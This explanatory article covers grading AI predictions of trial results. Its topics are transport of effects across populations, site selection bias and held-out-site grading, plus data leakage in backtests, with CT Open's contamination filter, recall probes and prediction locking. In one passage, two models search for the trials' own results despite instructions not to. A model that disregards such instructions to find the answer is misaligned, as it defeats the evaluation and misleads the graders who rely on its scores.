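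Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl call this problem transportability. Their method uses a causal diagram of both populations, marked with where they may differ, to determine which characteristics to reweight by, if any. Reweighting by the wrong characteristic can make the estimate less accurate. In an example adapted from theirs, the drug's effect depends only on age, and the trial's city and the target city have the same mix of ages. In the trial's city, 80% of younger people and 20% of older people speak a second language, while in the target city 80% of both groups do, because the schools have always taught it. In the trial, the drug's effect is 26 points among people who speak a second language and 14 among those who don't, because most of the speakers are young. Reweighting by language gives 0.8 × 26 + 0.2 × 14 = 23.6 points for the target city, but the true effect is 20 in both cities.

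Even a perfect choice of characteristics covers only some of the ways sites can differ. Allcott defines a site as the combination of a population, an economic environment, and a treatment as it is delivered there. Reweighting can adjust for the population's measured characteristics, but it can't adjust for badly trained tutors or a city where most children already have private lessons.

Allcott points out that the first assumption concerns the treatment's effect, not the outcome without treatment. It is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the trial's control group, after reweighting, to have the same outcomes as untreated people in the target population. In the energy trials he studied, checking for such a match was uninformative because untreated electricity use depended largely on the weather, while the effects differed between sites for many other reasons.

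### Early sites and later sites

Opower's randomized trials are the best evidence on how well results from one population predict effects in another. Opower, a US company, sends households a two-page letter that compares their energy use with their neighbors' and gives tips for saving energy. By February 2013 it had run 111 trials with 8.6 million households at 58 electric utilities. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict first-year effects at the next 101.

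Conditions for the prediction were about as favorable as could be expected. The first ten sites had 508,295 households across the country, and Allcott could adjust for 12 characteristics, such as income, home ownership and previous energy use. The letter was nearly the same everywhere, whereas job training programs may differ greatly from place to place. Still, the predictions overstated the average saving at the later sites by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. This is a large error, given that media reports based on early results put the program's savings at around 2%. In a nationwide program, the error would amount to $560 million to $920 million worth of electricity.

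The early sites weren't a random sample. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the program, and their customers responded more to the letters. Utilities also tended to start with households that used a lot of electricity and so had more to save, then expand to others. For-profit utilities mostly joined later and had smaller effects, perhaps because their customers trusted them less. Allcott calls this site selection bias, meaning that a site's chance of adopting or evaluating a program is correlated with the program's effect there.

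Averaging over more early sites reduces the error from ordinary variation between sites, which goes in both directions, but not the error from site selection bias, which goes in one direction. An AI system that had read the early Opower results and predicted 2% for every site would look very accurate if graded on the early sites and too optimistic if graded on the later ones. Even after 111 trials, Allcott doubts that anyone could make an unbiased prediction for the whole country, because the sites also differ in ways he couldn't measure.

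The same problem arose in medicine in the 1990s, when two large trials of carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a clogged artery in the neck, accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues, whose work Allcott cites, then found significantly higher death rates at hospitals that had not taken part, and concluded that drugs might have been better for some patients there. A correct prediction of the operation's benefit in ordinary hospitals could therefore look too pessimistic when compared with those trials.

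The scale used to express the effect also matters. The Opower effects varied much more between sites in kilowatt-hours than in percentages (the coefficient of variation was 57% higher), so Allcott extrapolated percentages. For the same reason, a predicted hazard ratio for a drug will often transfer better to a new population than a predicted difference in percentage points.

Observational data is still not a better standard for grading these predictions. For Opower, Allcott found that randomized trials at other sites were more informative than non-experimental estimates from the same site.

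### Who runs the program

Trial results vary more in developing countries, partly because the programs do. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found large differences between the results of similar programs. Her data covered 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of intervention, according to *Generalisability*, a chapter on Jason Collins's blog. Government-run programs had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she controlled for sample size.

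An early version of the study, quoted in the forum post *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, found that if one trial of a program showed a significant benefit, there was a 61% chance that the next result would not be significant. Some of those non-significant results come from low statistical power, so the figure overstates how often the programs truly worked in one place and not in another.

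Tessa Bold and colleagues studied a program in Kenya that gave primary schools extra teachers on short contracts. A charity hired the teachers for some schools, and the government hired them for others. Test scores rose where the charity did the hiring but not where the government did. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation* (Vivalt 2015) cites this work as evidence that similar programs in similar environments can have different results.

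Reweighting by the pupils' characteristics would not have predicted this failure, because the two groups of schools had similar pupils. An AI system's prediction that extra contract teachers will raise scores in Kenya could be right or wrong depending on who hires the teachers, so a prediction about a policy should include the organization that will carry it out.

### Using measured differences to predict unmeasured ones

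If reweighting doesn't remove the differences between places, measured characteristics may still help a grader judge how large the remaining difference is likely to be. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler examined this in *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), using studies repeated at many sites. They split the difference between two sites into covariate shift, a difference in measured characteristics, and conditional shift, a difference that remains among people with the same measured characteristics.

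Covariate shift did not fully explain the differences between sites. Prediction intervals contained the results from other sites too rarely, whether they assumed the sites were alike as they stood or only after reweighting. But covariate shift helped predict the size of the conditional shift, and intervals based on this relationship had the intended coverage without being needlessly wide.

A trial therefore deserves more weight when its participants closely resemble the target population, and needs a wide margin, even after reweighting, when they are very different. This rule can fail when places differ in something unrelated to the participants. In the Kenyan schools, the pupils were similar, so a grader following the rule would have wrongly expected only a small difference between the two versions of the program.

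### MARVEL and MIRACLE

An AI system can make a mistake by copying the result of a trial in one population into its prediction for another. Wang and colleagues, who built the CT Open platform, give an example. They asked Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight language model that could search the web, about a Chinese stroke trial called MIRACLE. The model found MARVEL, an earlier trial of the same drug, but Wang and colleagues report that the model did not account for MIRACLE having enrolled a subgroup that MARVEL had excluded.

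Both trials gave patients the same dose of the steroid methylprednisolone for three days, alongside a procedure that removes the clot from a blocked brain artery, but they differed in other ways. The MARVEL figures below come from *Methylprednisolone as Adjunct to Endovascular Thrombectomy for Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The MIRACLE figures come from its published protocol, *Methylprednisolone as Adjunct to Endovascular Thrombectomy for Acute Ischemic Stroke Patients*. ASPECTS is a score from 0 to 10 for brain scans, and a lower score means more damage.

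| | MARVEL | MIRACLE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,680 | 902 planned |
| Brain damage at entry | ASPECTS of 3 to 10 | ASPECTS below 6, or at least 50 mL of damaged tissue |
| Time since the patient was last well | Up to 24 hours | Up to 12 hours |
| Main outcome | Disability at 90 days | Death within 90 days |

The populations partly overlap, since a patient with a score of 4 could have joined either trial. MARVEL excluded only the most severe cases in MIRACLE, such as patients with a score below 3. MARVEL's results may therefore provide a good deal of evidence about some of MIRACLE's patients but no direct evidence about others.

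The difference in outcomes is just as important. MARVEL found no significant improvement in disability, its main outcome (odds ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.25). But significantly fewer patients died within 90 days on the steroid (23.2%) than on placebo (28.5%). A model that transferred "no significant benefit" from MARVEL's main outcome to MIRACLE's would be using a result for the wrong outcome as well as the wrong population.

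A forecaster could start from MARVEL's risk ratio for death, 0.84, and apply it to the sicker patients in MIRACLE. If 40% of MIRACLE's placebo patients die, the steroid would lower the death rate to 33.6%, a difference of 6.4 points with a standard error of about 3.2. Even if the ratio were the same in both trials, MIRACLE would have only about a 50% chance of a significant result. The forecaster should lower that chance for the most damaged patients, whom MARVEL never tested, or raise it if there is a biological reason to expect a larger benefit.

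Results can also fail to carry over from one year to the next. In MARVEL, the odds ratio for less disability with the steroid was 1.25 while China kept strict COVID-19 controls and 0.95 after the government relaxed them. The gap is about two standard errors, but it comes from one of ten subgroup comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

Qwen2.5-14B's mistake was not unusual. Wang and colleagues also gave models the results of about 15 similar completed trials for each question and told them to reason about the differences. When a model changed from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing these trials, the trials were usually relevant, but the model had not adequately accounted for small, important differences from the trial in question. Providing the trials still improved scores modestly in many cases, so the remedy is to adjust better for those differences rather than withhold the trials.

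### Grading on places the system has not seen

To test whether a system can predict effects in new places, a grader needs trials in those places. Graders usually divide a program's sites into two groups, give the system the results from one group and ask it to predict the effects in the other. They should hold out whole sites or countries instead of a random sample of participants from every site, because a system that sees half of the participants at a site can copy their result as its prediction for the other half. If each half has a standard error of 2 points, the copied result would typically miss the other half's by about 2.8 points, while a result copied from one site to another would miss by 5.1.

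To test predictions about what will happen as a program expands, the grader should hold out the later sites. A random split of Opower's 111 sites would have put late sites in both the held-out group and the rest, hiding most of the site selection bias. If the remaining places never run a trial, holding out the later sites doesn't remove the bias from the results used for grading, but it does show how well the system predicts when the sites change.

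Before the system answers, the grader should write down the target population, including the place, the year and who will run the program. It also helps to ask the system for two estimates, the effect in the trial's population and the effect in the target population. The grader can check the first against the trial's result even if nobody ever runs a trial in the target population.

The baseline is a pooled estimate of the effect at earlier sites. When the true effect differs across sites, weighting each trial by 1/s², as before, gives large trials too much weight, because even a huge trial describes only one site. The weight should be one over the sum of the trial's squared standard error and the squared spread of true effects across sites. If two earlier trials have standard errors of 1 and 4, weighting by 1/s² gives the larger trial 94% of the weight, but with a spread of 3 it should get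 71%.

If ten earlier trials each have a standard error of 2 points, and true effects vary across sites with a standard deviation of 3 points, the pooled estimate of the average effect has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The predicted effect at one new site has a standard deviation of √(9 + 1.3), or about 3.2 points. A system that uses 1.1 points for its prediction about the mayor's city will be badly overconfident, and a grader who scores the full distribution on held-out sites will detect this.

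This pooled estimate has an expected squared miss of about 14.3 against the trial result at a new site. A perfect prediction would have 4, so the most skill a system could show is about 72%. Demonstrating any skill takes many sites. Suppose a system's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and are unrelated to the true effects. Its expected squared miss is 8, compared with 13 for predicting the exact average across sites. The grader would need about 65 held-out sites for this gap to reach two standard errors. The number of sites matters much more than the number of participants, and few programs have as many sites as Opower, so a grader will usually have to combine results from many programs.

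*Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2018) is the closest formal treatment of this kind of grading. Its method compares predictions by the decisions that would follow from them, and can test whether one way of predicting does significantly better than another. The paper applies the method to conditional cash transfers, which are payments to families who meet conditions such as keeping their children in school. The predictions for a country used experiments in other countries and data from that country before the program began. The method can compare economic models, effects extrapolated from elsewhere and expert opinion, so it could also evaluate an AI system's predictions.

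Scoring predictions by the decisions they lead to can reverse a ranking based on squared error. Suppose a cash transfer is worth its cost only where it raises school enrollment by more than 5 percentage points. In the target country, half of the children live in towns, where the true effect is 3 points, and half live in villages, where it is 9.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effect in towns, villages | 6, 8 | 4, 20 |
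| Mean squared error | 5 | 61 |
| Who would get the transfer | Everyone | Villages only |
| Net gain per 1,000 children | 10 | 20 |

System A's numbers are much closer to the truth, but its prediction for towns is on the wrong side of the threshold, so the government would pay for transfers that aren't worth their cost. System B's prediction for villages is more than twice the true effect, yet it leads to the best decision. As with the drug's side effects, the grade depends on the threshold, so the grader has to fix both the cost and the target population before seeing the results.

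## Keeping published results out of the prediction

Thousands of trials already have results, so a grader can give an AI system the design of a finished trial, ask what the trial found and score the answer the same day. Researchers call this a backtest. But the result may be in the system's training text, or the system may find it on a web page during the test. A score inflated by this leakage is a poor measure of how well the system would predict the result of an unfinished trial.

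### How a result reaches the model

Language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, which may include a trial's journal article, news stories about it or patients discussing it in a forum. Even a faint trace of the result can distort the score. Suppose a system would predict a gain of 15 points without leaked information, and the trial found 5. If leaked information moves the prediction halfway to the result, to 10, the squared error falls from 100 to 25. In general, moving a prediction a fraction w of the way to the result shrinks the squared error to (1 − w)² of its original size, so moving it 30% of the way roughly halves the squared error.

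Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derived this rule for probability forecasts and tested it by deliberately adding leakage. They trained two copies of an open-weight model on the same extra text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. A single document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. In a drug backtest, leakage would therefore help most on surprising results, making the system seem unusually good at predicting failures that experts had missed.

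A system that can search the web may find a trial's published result during the test. Search engines can restrict results by date, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that these filters are unreliable. In a search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to pages from January to September 2024, one result dated January highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Publishers often update a page without changing its date. For example, a trial's registry entry usually goes online before the results exist, and the results are added later at the same address.

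Pages with the right dates can leak information too, because today's search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Similarly, a search for obesity drugs limited to pages from 2015 might put the drugs that later succeeded at the top.

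Graders can also go wrong by relying on the date of a trial's official results. Wang and colleagues found that registries can lag by years, and that the first mention of a result may be in an obscure article, a conference poster, a blog or a company's financial filing. Suppose a company tells investors in November 2024 that its drug met its main endpoint, then posts the results on the registry in 2027. A grader who uses the registry date would wrongly assume that the outcome could not appear in training data that runs up to 2025.

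Finally, the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues describe a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the question is being graded in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. Similarly, a trial that was due to finish in 2028 but appears in a 2026 backtest probably stopped early, perhaps because the drug was clearly working or clearly wasn't. Restricting the test to trials that ran to their planned end removes this clue.

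### Why a stated cutoff is not enough

Developers usually publish a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. One safeguard is to grade the model only on results that came out after that date. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) takes this approach, on the grounds that a model cannot have learned about later events in its initial training.

Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The date may not cover the user-preference data that developers collect after the initial training. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, at first gave no date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November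 15. This doesn't prove that the model was trained on later data, since newspapers had discussed a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

Sources can disagree about a model's stated cutoff. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) gives late 2024 for GPT-5.5 and early 2025 for Claude Opus 4.7, while Zhang and Stadie give December 2025 and January 2026. A grader who trusted the earlier dates could mistake a year of contaminated results for clean ones. The first forecasting question in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* closes at least 19 months after the cutoffs it lists. If Zhang and Stadie are right, the margin for these two models is about eight months, which is still reasonably safe.

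A model's release date is a stricter limit than its training cutoff, provided that nobody updates the model or its instructions afterwards. But Paleka and colleagues show that cutoffs are moving closer to release dates and that developers replace models faster, which leaves less time to test a current model on finished events. Comparing several models shortens that time further, because the results must come after every model's cutoff. *WorldReasoner* (2026) filters the questions separately for each model, and finds that without this filter, models with recent cutoffs can look much better at forecasting than they are. The drawback is that the models then answer different questions.

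Many researchers check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can falsely indicate leakage or miss it. They tested five leading models only on questions resolved after the models' cutoffs, so leakage was impossible if those dates were right, but four of the five did significantly better on the older questions. Training data can legitimately help a model more with questions resolved near its cutoff, for instance by including recent failures of similar drugs. This recency advantage produces the same pattern as leakage, and Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of backtest data can separate the two without outside information. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage.

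Zhang and Stadie mainly address leakage by comparing the model with a second one whose training data ended before any of the results appeared. If the second model's scores fall by 10 points from the earlier questions to the later ones, and the first model's fall by 15, the extra 5 points are an estimate of the leakage. This works only if, leakage aside, the age of a question affects both models' scores in the same way. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model than the one they were checking, the estimated leakage rose to 0.055. With a well-matched model, they found no significant leakage.

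### Telling a model to forget

Another idea is to tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models this instruction with 477 forecasting questions, some resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff and some after. The instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap between the two sets. Human forecasters had similar Brier scores on both (0.232 and 0.243), so the earlier questions weren't much easier.

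Asking the models to write out their reasoning didn't solve the problem either. About 98% of the reasoning contained no reference to later events, but the models still did better on the old questions. Models trained specifically for reasoning wrote the most consistent explanations and had the largest gaps. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) also found substantial leakage with ordinary prompts, and argues more generally that such instructions fail because models cannot judge when they learned a fact.

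On questions that resolved in late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204, although the two had similar scores on later questions. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to leakage, because the late-2024 questions resolved before DeepSeek's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. But DeepSeek's training data also covered more of the background to those events, so more recent knowledge could explain part of the gap.

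### How CT Open removes contaminated trials

CT Open, the platform that collects predictions of drug-trial results, tries to make sure that no result was public before a fixed date. Wang and colleagues start with more than 10,000 trials and filter them in these steps:

1. GPT-5.2 searches the web for any result from each trial, whatever its date, and stops when it finds one. Trials with no results can't grade anything, so the researchers discard them. About 2,000 remain.
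2. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 search separately for results from before the cutoff date. If either finds any, the trial is out.
3. The same two models search for results after the cutoff date, and a trial for which neither finds any is out.
4. An ordinary search engine looks for earlier results using the trial's title, its registration number and a query written by GPT-5. A separate search covers databases of medical papers and preprints.
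5. Software strips reference lists and links to related articles from each page, then works out when the page was published. If it finds several dates, it takes the earliest, which errs on the side of removing trials.
6. GPT-5 judges whether each page published before the cutoff is about the same trial, by comparing details such as the drugs, sponsors and number of patients, because news stories often omit the registration number. It then judges whether the page reports any result. Even a hint of success or failure removes the trial.

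This left 314 trials in the Winter 2025 set (cutoff January 31, 2025) and 240 in the Summer 2025 set (cutoff August 31, 2025). The researchers then searched for all of them in Embase, a subscription database that includes conference abstracts, and found no earlier results.

They also checked 50 trials by hand, which took two to four hours and more than 200 web pages per trial. They confirmed that 49 had no earlier results. The other was ambiguous because its lead investigator had posted a blurry photo of a conference poster on LinkedIn in 2024. Five language models showed no recall of the photo's contents, but the researchers still removed the trial.

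Wang and colleagues conclude that the procedure is at least 98% accurate, but 98% is the share in their sample of 50 trials, one of which was doubtful. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of contaminated trials extends to about 11%. The Embase check covers every trial, which makes a rate that high less likely, but it wouldn't catch results that appeared only in blogs or company filings.

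### Did Claude Opus 4.5 already know the results?

CT Open's procedure shows when results became public, but it can't stop those results from influencing a backtest of a model trained after that date. Wang and colleagues demonstrate this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which has a stated cutoff of August 31, 2025. Its training data could have included results from the Winter set but, if the cutoff is accurate, not from the Summer set. On endpoint questions, which ask whether a trial met a given endpoint, its balanced accuracy was 80.2% on the Winter set and 57.9% on the Summer set.

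Other systems' scores on the same questions fell as well.

| System | Endpoint, Winter | Endpoint, Summer | Change | Change on superiority questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.2 | 57.9 | −22.4 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5 | 77.6 | 58.2 | −19.4 | +2.5 |
| o3-mini | 70.2 | 59.5 | −10.8 | +3.6 |
| XGBoost | 74.9 | 63.3 | −11.6 | +6.3 |
| Random forest | 71.5 | 66.5 | −5.1 | −2.1 |

Wang and colleagues do not mark GPT-5 as possibly contaminated, yet its score fell almost as far. If GPT-5 is a clean and well-matched comparison, leakage accounts for only about 3 of the 22 points. The researchers also trained two conventional statistical models, XGBoost and random forest, on other trials. The Winter results can't have been in that training data, and both models' scores still fell, so the Summer endpoint questions were probably harder.

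However, some Winter results may have leaked into GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, six months after the Winter set's cutoff date. If so, the 3 points would be an underestimate. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, before the cutoff, so it is the safer comparison, and it gives an estimate of about 12 points. But o3-mini is a weaker model, and the GPT-3.5-Turbo example shows that a weak comparison exaggerates leakage. On this evidence, leakage explains at most about half of the fall, and perhaps none of it.

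The 3-point difference between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could also be due to chance. The Winter set has only 80 endpoint questions, and the trial missed the endpoint in just 14 of them. Getting one more of those 14 right raises balanced accuracy by 3.6 points, which is enough to produce the difference.

The other kinds of question don't support the leakage explanation much better. On the far more numerous superiority questions, Opus 4.5 did better on the clean set than on the possibly contaminated one, and its score rose by more than GPT-5's. Wang and colleagues write that Opus 4.5 beat both OpenAI models on superiority accuracy in the Winter set, but in their results GPT-5 scored 71.2% and Opus 4.5 scored 68.9%. The Summer set has only three comparative-effect questions where the arms differed significantly, too few for a useful comparison.

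### Probing for recall

A more direct test, called a recall probe, is to ask the model what each trial found, in a separate conversation from the prediction. If Opus 4.5 could state the results of some Winter trials and predicted those much better than the rest, the case for leakage would be stronger. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* runs separate recall and forecasting rounds with recent models and examines how the scores from the two are related.

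If a probe fails to draw out a published result, that doesn't prove the result was absent from the model's training data. GPT-4o's answer about the Biden–Xi meeting changed when the researchers changed the stated cutoff, so a probe's result can depend on its wording. A result may also influence a model's prediction even if the model can't state it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a different check, in which a language model searches the reasoning behind confident, correct forecasts for signs of foreknowledge, such as a future event described in the past tense. This can catch obvious leaks, but Li and colleagues found that leaked information can influence a forecast even when the reasoning shows no sign of it.

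Scores can also reveal leakage. If the grader divides each squared miss by the trial's squared standard error, as described earlier, even a system that knew every true effect would average about 1. Over 50 independent trials, that average would have a standard error of about 0.2, so a system averaging 0.5 has almost certainly seen some of the results. A higher average doesn't rule out leakage, though. If leakage moved a poor system's predictions halfway to the results, its average would fall from 8 to 2, and it would look like a good forecaster.

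### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use unpublished studies | Recall of journal articles and news about them | Earlier posters, talks or preprints; unpublished studies may have different results from published ones |
| Use trials that reported after the cutoff | Recall of final results, if the cutoff is right | Wrong cutoffs, and partial results that came out earlier |
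| Limit searches by date | Most direct lookups during the test | Updated pages, biased rankings and anything in the training data |
| Probe for recall | Grading on results that the model can state | Results that influence the prediction without the model stating them |
| Lock predictions in advance | Any use of results that came out after the lock | Results that were already public or known privately; the wait for new results |

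Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the unpublished part of their archive of survey experiments, and it still predicted the results well. This kind of test is rarely practical for drug trials, because sponsors seldom share unpublished results with outside graders.

If a backtested system can use the web, its searches must be limited by date, because systems do look for the answer. In CT Open's tests, two small open-weight models spent much of their search budget searching for the trial's own results, despite instructions not to. They found nothing, which Wang and colleagues take as further evidence that the benchmark is free of leaked results. But if the filter had missed a page, the models might well have found it.

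Locking predictions in advance offers the strongest protection, because results published later can't reach the system, whatever data it uses. But if the result appeared on a poster a year before the prediction, a locked prediction could repeat it, so the grader still needs to search for earlier results, as CT Open does. In CT Open's live challenges, participants submit predictions using any method before a three-month window opens, and the platform grades only trials whose results first became public during the window. This process can't rule out that a participant has heard the result from someone working on the trial.

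If a grader can't wait, the next best test uses a model released before the first public mention of any result in the test set. That model will often be one or two generations old, so its score may understate what current systems can do.

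## Working with the delay before trials report

Nobody can score a locked prediction until the trial finishes and someone publishes the result, which can take years. By then, people may have stopped using the model that made the prediction. The results that arrive first also aren't a representative sample of all results.

### How long the wait is

The trials in CT Open's Summer 2025 set first reported results after August 2025. About a third of them had started in 2024 or 2025, more than half between 2020 and 2023, and a tenth before 2020. Predictions made when these trials began would typically have taken several years to score.

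Part of the delay comes after a trial has collected the data for its main outcome. Section 801 of the US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires the sponsors of many trials to submit results to the registry ClinicalTrials.gov within one year of the primary completion date, when the last participant has the final measurement for the main outcome. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (Lancet, 2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 40.9% of them and, including late submissions, for 63.8%. The median time from primary completion to submission was 424 days.

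FDA (2026) reported an internal analysis in which 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. The figure in DeVito and colleagues' data was higher, at 36.2%, but the two counts select trials differently, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The agency can fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day, but its website shows no such fines in the last five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*.

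The law also leaves out many of the trials a grader would want. By DeVito and colleagues' criteria, it applied to about 7% of the trials on the registry. According to the National Library of Medicine, sponsors can delay posting if the product had no approval for any use when the trial finished, or if they are seeking approval for a new use of an existing product. Predictions about new drugs can therefore stay ungraded until a regulator decides. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, a study of neuropsychiatric drugs, found that sponsors posted results for 32 of 41 trials within 30 days of the drug's approval.

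Trials not covered by the law can take much longer to report. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found an average of 981 days between a trial's completion and the posting of its results. Experiments on social programs are also slow to be published. *Publication bias, time-lag bias, and place-of-publication bias in social intervention research* examined Swedish articles published between 1990 and 2019 and found an average of 65 months from the start of the study to publication.

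Registry dates can overstate the wait, since some results appear elsewhere first. A grader can also shorten the wait by choosing trials whose results are due soon. In CT Open, participants submit predictions by May 31 for results that appear from June, and the scores come out in early September. But predictions made this late can't help anyone decide whether to run a trial or how to design it, and more people may already know the results privately.

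### Grading a model that has been replaced

Suppose OpenAI's o3-mini had predicted the result of a trial on its release in January 2025, and the trial took its last measurement that month. After the median delay of 424 days, the result would have arrived in late March 2026. The score would have described a model two generations old, since OpenAI had by then released GPT-5, and Wang and colleagues were using a version of GPT-5.4 dated March 5, 2026, to check answers for CT Open.

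One remedy is to ask each new model the same question and lock its answer, until the trial's first result becomes public. In this example, o3-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 could all have had locked predictions for the same trial. The grader would learn how a nearly current model performs and whether newer models predict better. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a newer model may know about other trials that reported in the meantime. But a user choosing between an old model and a new one today faces the same difference.

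### Locking a prediction so that outsiders can check it

The simplest way to lock a prediction is to publish it on a site that records the date and doesn't let the forecaster change the entry. Similarly, researchers in the RCT-DUPLICATE project, which uses insurance records to predict trial results, posted their full protocols on ClinicalTrials.gov before comparing outcomes between treatments.

If the forecaster wants to keep the prediction secret until the trial reports, a cryptographic fingerprint can prove that it hasn't changed:

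1. Put the prediction, the details listed below and a long random string into one file.
2. Run a standard program such as SHA-256, which turns the file into a short code. Changing one digit of the file changes the code completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code.
3. Publish the code where an independent party dates it.
4. After the trial reports, publish the file. Anyone can then run the program and check that the codes match.

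Without the random string, the file would contain only "yes" or "no", and an outsider could identify the prediction by computing the code for each answer and checking which one the forecaster had published.

A fingerprint doesn't prevent cherry-picking, because a forecaster could lock "success" in one file and "failure" in another, then reveal only the one that turned out right. The forecaster should therefore publish a numbered list of all its locked files in advance, and the grader should count any unrevealed file as a wrong answer.

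| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The dated model version, not just the product name | Developers can change a model without changing its name |
| The full prompt, the settings and the number of runs | Answers vary with the wording and from run to run |
| The tools available and every page the system opened | Others can check those pages for leaked results |
| The date of the lock | The prediction counts only if it came before the first public result |
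| The estimand and a copy of the trial's registry entry | Sponsors sometimes change a trial after it starts |
| The score and the baseline | The forecaster can't choose a flattering score later |
| Rules for trials that stop early, change or never report | The grader can't make exceptions after seeing the result |

Trials often don't go to plan, so the last row matters. According to the Duke-Margolis Institute's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026), RCT-DUPLICATE predicted the results of seven ongoing trials. One of them, PRONOUNCE, stopped early because it enrolled too few patients and showed little evidence of an effect. SEPRA also had trouble enrolling patients, and its protocol changed several times. The completion dates of two others, the COBRRA trials, slipped by years.

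If a trial stops for lack of patients or money, the grader can still use its estimate, along with its larger standard error. For example, PRONOUNCE's 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.59 to 2.79. On the logarithmic scale, its standard error is about five times that of CAROLINA, another of the seven trials. With the weights described earlier, PRONOUNCE would count about one twenty-sixth as much as CAROLINA.

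If a trial stops for futility because interim data suggest that the treatment won't work, the grader should count it as a failure on questions about whether the drug succeeds. Suppose 40 of 100 trials succeed and 20 of the other 60 stop for futility. If the grader discards those 20, always predicting success is right 50% of the time instead of 40%.

If a sponsor changes the main outcome or the comparator, the system should make a new prediction, and the grader should keep the old one only if the researchers still report the original estimand. Predictions shouldn't expire, because an expiry date would remove the slowest trials, which are not a random sample.

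### Why early scores mislead

Suñé, Suñé and Montoro (2013), in *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication*, followed every drug trial that one hospital's ethics committee approved between 1997 and 2004. As the title indicates, trials that favored the new drug were more likely to be published and took a different amount of time to reach publication. Such studies are especially useful because they start from a list of approved trials, which includes those never published.

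The size of the delay is less certain. In the Swedish studies of social programs, articles with significant results took an average of 60.8 months from start to publication, and the others took 69.6. The researchers did not count the difference as significant (P = 0.021). *The Use of (Network) Meta-Analysis in Clinical Oncology* states that negative trials take perhaps two to three times as long, but it is a review article and doesn't measure the delay itself.

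Some trial results are never published. In the study of neuropsychiatric drugs, sponsors published all 72 positive trials from before FDAAA took effect but left 10 of the 29 others unpublished. Among later trials, they published all 35 positive ones and all six that were not positive. This is encouraging, but six trials are too few to show that the problem is gone. If 40% of trials without positive results still went unpublished, all six trials in a sample would be published about 5% of the time. The study also covers only approved drugs, and sponsors of failed drugs may have less reason to publish.

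To see how this affects a score, suppose an AI system predicts the results of 100 trials, of which 40 will be positive. After a year, 80% of the positive trials and 40% of the others have reported.

| | Positive | Not positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Reported within a year | 32 | 24 | 57% |
| Still unreported | 8 | 36 | 18% |

Suppose 40 of 100 trials are positive, but positive trials report sooner and make up 57% of those that report within a year. A system that always answers "positive" would score 57% after a year but only 40% once every trial has reported. Scoring early can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose an optimistic system is right about 80% of the positive trials and 50% of the others, while a cautious system is right about 50% of the positive trials and 80% of the others. The cautious system scores higher over all 100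 trials, 68% to 62%, but the optimistic one scores higher on those that report within a year, 67% to 63%.

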